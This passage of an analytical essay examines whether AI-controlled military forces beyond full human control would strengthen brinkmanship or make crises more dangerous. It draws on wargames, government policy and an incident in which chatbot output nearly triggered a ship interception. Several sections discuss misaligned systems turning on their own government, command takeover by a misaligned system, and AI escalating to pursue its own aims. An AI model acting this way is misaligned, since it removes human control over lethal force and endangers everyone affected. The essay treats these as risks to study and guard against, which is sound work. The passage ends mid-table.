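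AI forces might also make states more careful even when no one is making threats. Kennedy's former adviser McGeorge Bundy made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in the 1980s. He used the term "existential deterrence" for the caution that comes from the existence of large arsenals able to survive an attack. He argued that leaders avoid starting a war between nuclear states because they cannot know how it would unfold, regardless of their official doctrines or who has more warheads.

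The same could be true of AI forces. If neither government can rule out that its own machines or the other's would escalate, both have a reason to avoid situations that might trigger escalation. Payne makes this argument briefly, suggesting that the opacity of the AI on both sides should make everyone hesitate and so act as "a force for stability".

Bundy's argument relied on the destructiveness of nuclear weapons as well as on uncertainty. AI forces would add mainly to the uncertainty, so they would probably make little difference to leaders who already expect a clash to turn nuclear. They could matter more in conflicts that leaders now consider safe. A government that sends ships to harass a neighbour's fishing fleet relies on both navies to stop short of a battle. It might leave the fishermen alone if it thought that either navy's AI could start one anyway.

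Restraint of this kind works differently from a lever, because a lever needs the danger to fall when the target gives way. Residual risk is the chance of disaster that remains after the target has complied. If p is the chance of disaster when the target stands firm and r is the residual risk, then with the payoffs from the 1% example the target should give way only when

p > 0.01 + 0.99r.

If a concession would still leave a 5% risk, conceding makes sense only when standing firm carries a risk of about 6% or more. Machines that are almost as dangerous after a concession as before it are therefore a poor way to force one.

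AI forces beyond full control are still a good reason to avoid a crisis. Suppose a state has an even chance of gaining 10 from a crisis or gaining nothing, and nuclear war would again be worth −990. It should stay out if the crisis carries more than about a 0.5% chance of war, even if that chance would be the same whoever gave way. Danger that nobody can switch off therefore gives a state less leverage during a crisis but gives both sides more reason to avoid one, provided that the danger is lower when there is no crisis.

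### Why both sides might invest in safety

Fear of accidents can also lead states to prevent them. Horowitz and colleagues quote Wohlstetter's view that the threat of mutual destruction gave "every inducement to both powers to reduce the chance of accidental war." They add that nuclear states have spent vast sums to reduce the danger and that there is no known case of an accidental war.

Wohlstetter's example was the "fail-safe" procedure for American bombers. Bombers that took off on an uncertain warning would return to base unless they received a specific order to continue. Under the opposite rule, to continue unless recalled, a radio failure during a false alarm could send a few bombers on to start a war. With fail-safe, the same failure during a real attack would only keep a few bombers from retaliating. Under a similar rule, AI forces would stop fighting unless their commanders kept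 renewing the order.

The quotation leaves out Wohlstetter's condition that the inducement depended on a protected ability to retaliate, not just the power to destroy. If each side could wipe out the other's forces by striking first, he wrote, they would be like gunfighters in a Western, and waiting would be extremely risky. He also warned that some ways of protecting a force, such as keeping it on higher alert, make accidents more likely.

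Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies a similar optimism to AI. He thinks the known dangers of AI could make states more careful about where they use it, especially if they trust their ability to retaliate, whereas much of the writing on AI and nuclear risk makes strongly negative assumptions about how states will respond to uncertainty. Armed forces want reliable weapons, which gives them a reason to avoid unpredictable systems. Rivals also share an interest in avoiding unwanted war. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that set rules for American and Soviet ships meeting at sea.

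Horowitz's argument supports investment in safety better than it supports the idea that frightened states will avoid crises, since most of the caution he describes is about whether to rely on AI at all. He also expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and to judge it accurately only with experience, so leaders in the early period may not be frightened enough to be careful.

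The deterrent effect would also weaken if both governments spent enough on safety to make their AI forces controllable. Each would have one less reason to fear a crisis, and neither could use the risk of losing control to put pressure on the other. Mutual restraint could therefore be strongest while AI forces are still dangerous and both governments know it.

### What has to be true

For the lever to work, at least five things have to hold:

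- The rival thinks it reasonably likely that the government cannot call its forces off.
- The AI system will not back down for the reasons a president would. If its designers tell it to preserve the country it defends, the rival may be able to count on its restraint.
- The danger rises when the rival presses and falls when it stops, by more than the rival's critical risk.
- The government can keep the danger below its own limit.
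- The rival responds by giving way, and does not attack the machines or activate its own.

Mutual restraint does not need a believable threat or a danger that falls after a concession, but it has conditions of its own:

- Leaders on both sides recognise the danger, including the danger from their own machines.
- Each side can still retaliate after an attack, so neither gains by striking first.
- Governments can usually choose to stay out of a crisis, and their AI forces are much less dangerous when they do.
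- Competition for faster weapons does not outweigh the shared interest in safer ones.

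## The case that AI forces beyond full control would make crises more dangerous

Pessimists expect the competition for faster weapons to outweigh the shared interest in safer ones. Johnson, who applied Schelling's theory directly to AI-enabled warfare, concludes that the risks of leaving something to chance in such warfare rule out any likely bargaining gain. He admits that his argument, like Schelling's, is mostly deductive, because there is so little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate.

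Johnson does not estimate the danger, but even a small one could outweigh the benefit of activating these forces. With the payoffs from the 1% example, a government gains 10 if its rival gives way and loses 990 in a nuclear war. Even if its AI forces were so frightening that the rival always gave way, activating them would be a mistake if there were more than a 1% chance that they would start a nuclear war before the concession took effect. Much of the case against such forces is about what could happen in that time.

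### Less time to give way

Brinkmanship takes time because the rival has to notice the danger, decide to concede and get the message through, and the threatener then has to reduce the danger. Suppose a government can tolerate a 1% total risk of nuclear war, and active AI forces carry a 0.1% risk per hour. The total would reach that limit after about ten hours. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles six days after Kennedy announced the quarantine of Cuba. Over six days, the same hourly risk adds up to about 13%. To keep the total to 1% for that long, the hourly risk would have to be about 1 in 14,000.

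Armed forces have a reason to build fast systems anyway. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, explain that a weapon reacts sooner if it doesn't have to wait for a signal from its operator. They expect people to keep only general oversight and decisions that can wait a few minutes. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate authority to machines only in fields that move faster than people can react, such as cyber warfare. But he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

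The main loss would be people's chance to check whether a warning of attack is real. Cold War warning systems gave false alarms of nuclear attack when sunlight reflected off clouds and when someone fed in a training tape by accident. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so people had time to find out that the alarms were false. Altmann and Sauer argue that armed forces give up this safeguard when they let weapons act without waiting for people.

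Speed also makes it harder to communicate. Johnson says a leader in a crisis has to show both resolve and a willingness to hold fire, and he expects time pressure to crowd out such subtle signals. RAND, an American research organisation, expects machines to be worse than people at understanding these signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If an AI system mistakes a rival's retreating fleet for one manoeuvring to attack, the rival may be no safer for backing down.

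### Flash crashes and flash wars

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones deployed close together during a severe crisis. Each swarm's software has to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fight. One swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, and the swarm takes evasive action or fires. The other swarm responds, and the fighting escalates. Some analysts call this a "flash war". The escalation is inadvertent if both swarms work as intended, though a malfunction could also set it off.

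Rival governments could not test beforehand how their swarms would interact, because neither would share its software with the other. A government might test its own swarm thoroughly and still not know how much risk it was creating, because the risk also depends on the rival's swarm. Altmann and Sauer quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre's view that victory in swarm combat may depend more on having the best algorithms than on having the best hardware, which gives each side a strong reason to keep its algorithms secret.

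Programs already interact this way in commerce. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same out-of-print biology textbook. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Each round raised both prices by roughly a quarter, and the book reached $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was more serious. American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. US regulators traced the worst of the fall to a program that was selling a large block of stock-index futures, contracts tied to the level of the market. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. An automatic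 safeguard then halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

In a flash war, defensive moves would drive escalation much as trading volume drives selling in a flash crash. Each side's software would classify the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack and respond with further precautions.

The comparison is imperfect, and some of the differences suggest that war would be more dangerous. Altmann and Sauer note that a stock exchange has an authority that can impose rules on every trader, whereas international politics has none. The leading military powers could agree to limit how their swarms interact, but Altmann and Sauer think none would accept the loss of capability. Exchanges were also able to cancel many of the most extreme trades after the crash, whereas military losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed.

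Other differences make war seem less prone to runaway escalation than trading. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of times at almost no cost, but drones run out of fuel and ammunition. A flash war might end within an hour, and leaders would then have to decide whether to go on fighting, the choice Pauly and McDermott emphasise. The flash crash is therefore better evidence that machines could start a fight nobody wanted than that the fight would become nuclear. The nuclear danger would be greater if drone swarms threatened nuclear forces or their command systems. Altmann and Sauer think swarms could do so, and that this would also strengthen the temptation to strike first.

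A flash war also needs fast autonomous forces on both sides, as Altmann and Sauer accept. In Payne's view, AI forces give the most leverage to a state that is alone in activating them, so a state with a monopoly might get more leverage with less danger. But the monopoly probably wouldn't last. Autonomy is mostly software, which is easy to copy or steal, and any country that can build armed drones could add it. The number of countries developing armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016.

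### Errors that people can't explain

If an AI system launches an unexpected attack, even its operators may be unable to work out why, whereas investigators can ask a frightened crew that fires by mistake what they thought they saw. The government using the system might then be unable to tell the rival whether the attack was a mistake or whether it would happen again. The rival would probably suspect a deliberate attack anyway, because leaders tend to see their opponents as more disciplined than those opponents really are.

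Johnson also argues that handing nuclear launch to a machine creates more ways for outsiders to interfere. A hacker, working for a third country or independently, might disable the system so that it doesn't launch when it should, or feed it false evidence so that it launches when it shouldn't. This is a particular problem for brinkmanship, because a government cannot promise its rival that a hacker will stop when the rival gives way, so the chance of such an attack is part of the residual risk.

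### People who trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Johnson suggests that people may do this because they assume the output rests on hard science, assume the machine is working at a speed and complexity beyond them, or fear that it will outsmart them. He expects people in a crisis to treat an algorithm's judgment as authoritative, though he cites no experiment with leaders in a real or simulated crisis.

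A recent incident fits his argument. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, disclosed on CNN on 18 September that a report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, had warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what CNN learned from four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable. Aircraft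 took off and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Officials called off the operation only after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

One anonymous source said the episode "almost started a war", but boarding the ship might not have led to war, since the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did not lead to one.

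The incident is evidence of the danger of people relying on AI, but we can learn little from it about machines that act alone. The chatbot controlled no weapons. An analyst chose to use it and circulate its output, and other people sent up the aircraft and later stopped the operation. The incident also wasn't brinkmanship, since nothing suggests that anyone in Washington was trying to frighten Beijing, and China could not have backed down in response to a danger it didn't know about.

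It does show that keeping people in charge of the final decision is not enough if they act on a machine's mistakes. CNN found that the US military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The time needed to intercept a ship probably also helped, because a false warning of incoming missiles would have left officials only minutes to check.

### A cheaper way to back down

One of Johnson's points counts against his own conclusion. If the danger comes from something neither leader fully controls, he argues, a crisis becomes less of a test of their resolve. A leader who steps back loses less reputation and status, because he can say he was avoiding an accident rather than giving in to an enemy.

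Schelling's formula shows how this could help the threatener. Suppose a target with the usual payoffs would lose 10 in reputation by conceding to an ordinary threat, which makes its critical risk 2%. If fear of the machines gives it a respectable excuse, so that it loses no reputation by conceding, its critical risk falls to 1%. The threatener could then get its way with half the risk.

But the threatener can use the same excuse. Its own critical risk also falls, and a target that knows this has a reason to wait for the threatener to back down first. The change helps whichever side had less reputation at stake, because its opponent's tolerance for risk drops further. The winner may also gain less, since a rival that backs away from a machine hasn't shown that it would back away from the government next time. And if leaders expect that they can retreat without losing much reputation, they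 may get into more crises.

The excuse also depends on where people think the danger came from. It is convincing if both sides' AI forces created a risk neither government wanted, but much less convincing if one government activated its forces to extract a concession, because the target's public will see that its rival chose to create the danger. Conceding could then look like giving in to blackmail.

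### RAND's wargame

RAND studied whether fast machines would make a conflict escalate and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The lead researcher, Yuna Wong, described the scenario in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China had become the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems.

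The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but the carrier was not modern enough for this to matter much. China then only watched as the United States and Japan, with their ships' missile defences set to act fully autonomously, held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

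China's AI next directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. In Wong's words, "It was a different game after that." China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, causing damage and casualties. The allies withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

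RAND's explanation is that China left many decisions to AI but had people aboard its submarine, while the allies kept people in charge of decisions and relied more on unmanned forces. China's machine-led moves confused the Americans, and the loss of a Chinese crew gave China a strong reason to retaliate. China may also have thought that attacking unmanned ships and aircraft was fairly safe because nobody died, but the allies found the attacks unacceptable.

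RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that people didn't expect and couldn't manage. But the order of moves suggests that people were also responsible for much of the escalation. The machines helped create the confrontation, but the side that kept people in charge was the first to kill anyone. It sank the submarine on purpose because it had decided that China had gone too far.

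The result also complicates Johnson's claim that the danger cancels any gain in bargaining. China had delegated more to its machines, and it controlled when the conflict escalated. Its opponents were in retreat when the game ended. RAND noted that the allies' more cautious approach had left them reacting to China's moves. An attack on China's carriers might have ended that advantage, but a government watching the game could reasonably conclude that delegating more to machines is advantageous.

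A single game can reveal a path to war but not how likely that path is. Other players might have ignored the blockade or negotiated after losing the cargo ship. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios.

*Algorithmic Stability* reports on a larger experiment that found less effect. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial to examine how people respond when they are unsure how far a rival power has adopted AI. Different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally tried to combine several kinds of pressure in responding to the crisis.

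CSIS's finding doesn't contradict RAND's, because CSIS studied how people react to a rival's AI, while much of the trouble in RAND's game began with what the AI did. It does count against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes leaders reckless. It also raises a problem for the argument that AI forces would deter, which depends on leaders becoming more careful when they fear a rival's AI.

### Could AI buy time instead?

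Military AI could also make crises safer. Johnson accepts that AI tools can sort large amounts of data quickly, give commanders a better picture of the battlefield and, at first sight, give them more time to deliberate. The tools could also relieve exhausted officials and make them less prone to bias and groupthink. According to Altmann and Sauer, supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines have no fear or instinct for self-preservation, so they could delay returning fire when a frightened crew would shoot.

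A second AI system could also check the first. If each of two warning systems wrongly reports an attack on one day in 100, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But systems that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, in which case the second would make people more confident but not much safer. A similar check might have caught the error about the Chinese ship if it had gone back to the original intelligence instead of just reviewing the finished report.

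Johnson replies that the same tools also speed up the fighting, which uses up the time they save. If both governments can analyse a warning ten minutes faster, each could use those minutes to think or could act sooner, and neither can be sure which the other will do. He also doubts that new technology will lead leaders to consult more widely. Whether leaders keep the extra time probably depends on what the AI does. They may be able to when it only helps them interpret a warning, but they will find it harder when it controls weapons that face an equally fast opponent.

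Even if AI does give governments more time to respond, that is little help to a government that wants to use its AI forces for brinkmanship, because the extra time makes escalation easier to stop.

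## The case that states would refuse to give up control, and what they have done so far

A government might never want to use its AI forces for brinkmanship. Leaders and generals work hard to ensure that weapons fire only on their orders, and forces they could not fully control would undo that work. If governments refuse to give up control, it hardly matters whether such forces would deter a rival or provoke one. But the danger of uncontrolled escalation could also arise without anyone choosing it, and a leader could then exploit it.

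### Why governments want to keep control

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options because they want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. Armed forces like to have full control of their weapons, especially those that can kill on a mass scale. He thinks a key obstacle to the US military adopting AI is that it is hard to test thoroughly.

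AI that might escalate without orders would cause other problems for the state that deployed it. If commanders can't predict when it will attack, they can't rely on it to attack when they need it to, or to stop once they have agreed to a ceasefire. A government might win the concession it wanted and then lose it because its drones sank a troopship that was already leaving. Worse, a misaligned system might turn on its own government.

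Schelling's black box could harm its owner only by starting a war that also harmed the rival. AI forces that might turn on their owner add a danger that the rival does not share. In the earlier example, the threatener could tolerate almost a 2% risk of nuclear war, and the target would give way at just over 1%. If the threatener's AI forces also had a 1% chance of turning on it, with results as bad for it as nuclear war, then under Schelling's formula it would have to keep the risk of nuclear war below 1%, which is too low to make the target give way.

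Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, explains how this danger could grow as machines replace soldiers. Armies demand obedience, but soldiers have a little room to question or delay an order, or to refuse one that is plainly illegal. Machines that always obey remove that check. A hacker, coup plotter or misaligned system that gained control at the top could then take command of much of the force.

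Torges suggests borrowing safeguards from nuclear command. Codes can confirm that an order is genuine, and commanders can limit how much of the force any one person or computer can reach. Governments can also check the orders themselves, for example by requiring two people to agree before the force acts. Torges expects commanders to want the codes and limits, which protect their own control, but to resist checks on their orders.

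Torges does not discuss brinkmanship, but his argument implies that commanders will want safeguards that weaken the threat. If they limit how much of the force any one AI system can control, a system that escalates on its own can use only that part, and the rival has less to fear. A government that wanted to keep the danger high would have to persuade its own commanders to give up these safeguards.

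Replacing officers with machines would also remove people who might refuse a rash order, making it easier for a frightened or angry leader to escalate. Pauly and McDermott think much of the chance in brinkmanship comes from leaders who lose control of themselves, and machines that obey such leaders would add to it.

### Which governments might take the risk

Horowitz expects some governments to be less careful than others. The more confident a nuclear state is in its second-strike capability, the less reason it has to accept AI that is fast but unreliable. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war has more to gain from a system that can react without its leaders. He suggests that automation might tempt North Korea or even Pakistan.

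American choices fit this theory. The US Air Force considered whether its new B-21 bomber should be able to fly nuclear missions without a crew and decided against it. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general then in charge of the country's nuclear bombers, said "I like the man in the loop".

Russia is a harder case. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a large nuclear weapon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. But Russia has a very large arsenal and should have little doubt that it could retaliate, so fear for its second strike doesn't obviously explain these weapons. Horowitz points instead to Russia's conventional weakness compared with the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Russia could also build uncrewed weapons and still have people decide when to use them.

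AI could make governments less confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, by helping a rival track missile submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Horowitz doubts that this would make a first strike safe, because a truck can move before a missile reaches it and submarines are hard to follow underwater. But a government that believes its forces are vulnerable may turn to automation even if that belief is wrong.

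Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and AI could let a few loyal people direct a large force. Horowitz thinks this might make autocrats more willing to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems.

None of these governments would be trying to make its forces less predictable. An autocrat who replaces soldiers with machines wants more control, and a state that fears a first strike wants to be certain it can retaliate. The Russian think tank PIR Center suggests in *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons* that AI in nuclear command could strengthen deterrence by making retaliation inevitable. Such a threat would be automatic and leave nothing to chance. Horowitz's theory therefore helps predict who might build dangerous systems, but it gives no reason to think they would want the danger. He also stresses that it is too early for evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability.

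### A danger that nobody chooses

A government can lose control of its forces without meaning to. Torges starts from the "loyal wingman" model, in which the pilot of one aircraft directs a handful of drones. The next step is a lead drone that takes an order such as "suppress the air defenses in that sector" and works out what each drone in a swarm should do. Another system could then direct several lead drones, with further layers added until the only person left is at the top. Each step offers a faster or cheaper force, and once a rival has taken it, a government may feel that it has to follow.

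Small steps could add up to a risk that no leader would accept all at once. If ten decisions each added an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the combined chance would be almost 10%. The officials who made the tenth decision might think only about the 1% it added.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that a leader who faces near-certain defeat without a dangerous AI system might knowingly choose a 10% chance of catastrophe with one, even if the catastrophe would be far worse than defeat.

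The choice can make sense on Schelling's kind of arithmetic. Suppose the leader values victory at 10, defeat at −100 and catastrophe at −990, and has a 95% chance of defeat without the system. If the system would bring certain victory unless it caused a catastrophe, he should accept up to about a 10.5% chance of catastrophe. If, barring catastrophe, it would give him only an even chance of victory, his limit falls to about 5%. The risk he should accept therefore depends on how much he trusts the system as well as how desperate he is. Horowitz expects people to trust new technology too much, which would push leaders towards the gamble. A leader who counts only his own country's losses will also accept more risk than the rest of the world would want him to.

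Once forces like these exist, a leader could use them for brinkmanship even though nobody built them for that. He could truthfully tell a rival that his navy automated its ships to keep up with other navies, and that he is no longer sure he could stop the ships. Kennedy didn't plan for Soviet crews to shoot down an American plane over Cuba, but the incident gave him and Khrushchev a reason to settle quickly.

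The leader would still need a way to raise and lower the danger, such as sending AI-directed ships into disputed waters and bringing them home if the rival backs down. If competition produced the danger, the rival has probably automated its ships too, so the leader would lack the advantage Payne sees in being the only one with such forces. The leader may also have little idea how large the risk is, because nobody set out to create it.

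The drift may at least be slow. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania institute that Horowitz directs, argues in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that armed forces absorb AI much more slowly than AI research advances, and that the speed of military adoption is what matters. It therefore thinks agreements made now could stay relevant for years. This gives governments time to notice that they are losing control, though competition may still discourage them from acting.

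### What governments have promised about nuclear launch

Governments have made their strongest commitments on keeping people in charge of nuclear launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper to the United Nations promising human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

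Congress also declared it national policy, in section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires a deliberate human act. The section states policy and does not ban any particular system.

A stricter rule may follow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

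These commitments support the view that leaders want to keep control, but they have required little of governments so far. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the agreement between Biden and Xi is not binding. He also notes that an early draft of the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version, which about 60 countries have endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons.

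Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says governments have not agreed on what "human in the loop" means or how to enforce it. A treaty looks unlikely soon. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

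Russia has promised less than France, China, Britain and the United States. Horowitz lists those four, but not Russia, as having said that they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that it considers human control of weapons that use AI "an important constraint", and that responsibility for using force lies with a human decision-maker. That statement covers military AI in general and leaves open several ways of exercising control. Russia's position gives a rival less reassurance, though it does not show that Russia plans to automate a launch.

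Promises about launch also still allow a lot of AI use elsewhere in nuclear systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. A year later, the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put AI tools into their nuclear command systems to process information faster. The situation may have changed during that year, or the two may disagree about what counts as integration. Shanahan's own article quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping people in authority.

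Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the greatest danger may lie outside launch authority. AI could change what commanders believe and rush their decisions, as the report about the Chinese ship nearly did. A leader misled by AI could start a war by mistake. He can't threaten others with that danger while he is unaware of it, so it adds more to the risk of war than to anyone's bargaining power.

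### Conventional and cyber forces

States have committed to much less on conventional and cyber forces, where they would also be most likely to give AI freedom to act. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons. It dates from 2012, and the 2023 version was still in force in mid-2026. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review some weapons. One of its stated purposes is to reduce the chance that a weapon will attack something its operators did not intend.

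That purpose is the opposite of cultivating uncertainty, but the directive leaves large gaps. It does not clearly define an appropriate level of judgment or cover autonomous cyber weapons. The Pentagon can also revise it without a vote in Congress. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

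The Senate committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law in more detail. It would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the Pentagon record how systems select targets and keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A government that wanted unpredictable forces would have little reason to accept such rules. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee wants far more autonomous weapons and tighter control of them.

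The Trump administration has focused mostly on adopting military AI quickly and at scale. In June 2026 Trump directed the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon also sought to triple its spending on autonomous warfare, with $74 billion for drones and defences against them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Xinhua (*U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"*, 2026). Its budget request for the same year would have cut by two-thirds the office that tests weapons in realistic conditions. The Senate committee wants that office to check that autonomous systems work as expected.

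On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The command needs authorisation from Congress. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the officials setting it up want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to their memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

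The memo makes the command responsible for quickly building large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap weapons. This mission fits Torges's account of how a government could lose control while pursuing something else, but nothing in it suggests that the Pentagon wants to frighten rivals with forces it cannot control. The command could also concentrate control in the way Torges warns about, though that depends on whether it will direct forces in battle or mainly buy equipment and train people.

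This record supports only part of Horowitz's argument. American officials still treat loss of control as a fault, as he would expect. But he also expects the difficulty of testing AI to slow its adoption, and in 2026 the administration pushed for faster adoption while proposing to cut testing. Horowitz allows for this in a footnote, where he imagines cautious armed forces in conflict with leaders who want AI sooner. Leaders who value control may still weaken it if they think they are falling behind.

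Other countries also face few firm limits. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, Russia argues that autonomous weapons need no new rules, though it emphasises that operators should be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. Some Russian drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets the operator stay in control despite jamming. An army could also respond to jamming by building drones that need no operator, so jamming can lead to more human control or less. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* that most of the world's governments have backed a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, but such resolutions are not binding.

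### What a deliberate threat would look like

None of these promises, laws or reorganisations shows a government developing unpredictable AI as a threat. Reiter's conclusion that no state has given a computer the power to start a war also suggests that governments have not done this, as does Shanahan's view of nuclear command in 2025. Neither conclusion rules it out for conventional or cyber forces, where governments disclose less about how much their systems can do on their own.

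A government that had lost some control by accident would usually want to fix the problem or hide it, whereas one that had deliberately cultivated the danger for leverage would have to make sure its rival knew. The clearest evidence of a deliberate policy would therefore be an official warning a rival that AI forces might escalate and that nobody could stop them, in a message like Khrushchev's to Harriman. If the message were private, outsiders might learn of it only years later from archives or memoirs.

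The design of the forces could provide further evidence. Engineers might leave out a recall mechanism that would have worked without slowing the forces down, or reject a fail-safe rule like the one for American bombers. Timing would also matter, because a government using its forces to pressure a rival would activate them or move them closer when a dispute began, and stand them down when the rival gave way.

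Design and timing alone would not prove intent. A commander might remove a communications link because hackers could exploit it, and governments also put ordinary forces on alert in a crisis. The evidence of intent would be much stronger if officials had also told the rival that the forces could not be recalled, or if internal documents described the uncertainty as useful.

Shanahan warns, however, that the mere perception that a state is considering less human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising. A rival could therefore treat a government's automated forces as a threat even if the government automated them only to save money.

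## Whether an AI acting on its own goals is like a random accident

AI forces can coerce a rival only if they create the right kind of danger, whether a government builds them for leverage or only to save money. An AI system that escalates to serve its own aim is less like Schelling's roulette wheel than like a third decision-maker in the crisis, with its own reasons for choosing when to act.

### What kind of risk can coerce

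Schelling never listed the properties a risk needs for brinkmanship to work, but his examples imply four:

- It rises as the crisis deepens.
- It falls when the target complies.
- Both sides know roughly how large it is.
- It does not respond to what either side wants. Governments can change the risk by sending forces in or pulling them out, but wanting peace must not be enough to guarantee it.

How much the risk falls when the target complies matters as much as how large the risk is. In the standard example, winning is worth 10 to the target, conceding 0 and nuclear war −990. If standing firm carries a 2% risk of war, it is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 990 = −10 on average. Conceding is worth 0 if it ends the danger, so the target concedes. But suppose a 1.5% risk of war would remain even if the target conceded. Conceding is then worth −0.015 × 990 = −14.85 on average, so the target does better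 by standing firm, even though standing firm is as dangerous as before.

Making the danger larger doesn't solve this, because the threat works only if conceding reduces the risk enough. A target that faces a 30% risk if it stands firm and 29.5% if it concedes should stand firm, but it should concede if doing so removes a risk of only 1.2%. At low levels of risk, these payoffs require a reduction of about one percentage point.

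The three ways in which AI forces could escalate without orders fit these properties to different degrees.

| | Malfunction | Machine interaction | AI initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises as the crisis deepens | Usually | Yes, perhaps steeply | Depends on the aim |
| Falls when the target complies | Usually | If the forces separate | Only if the aim no longer favours escalation |
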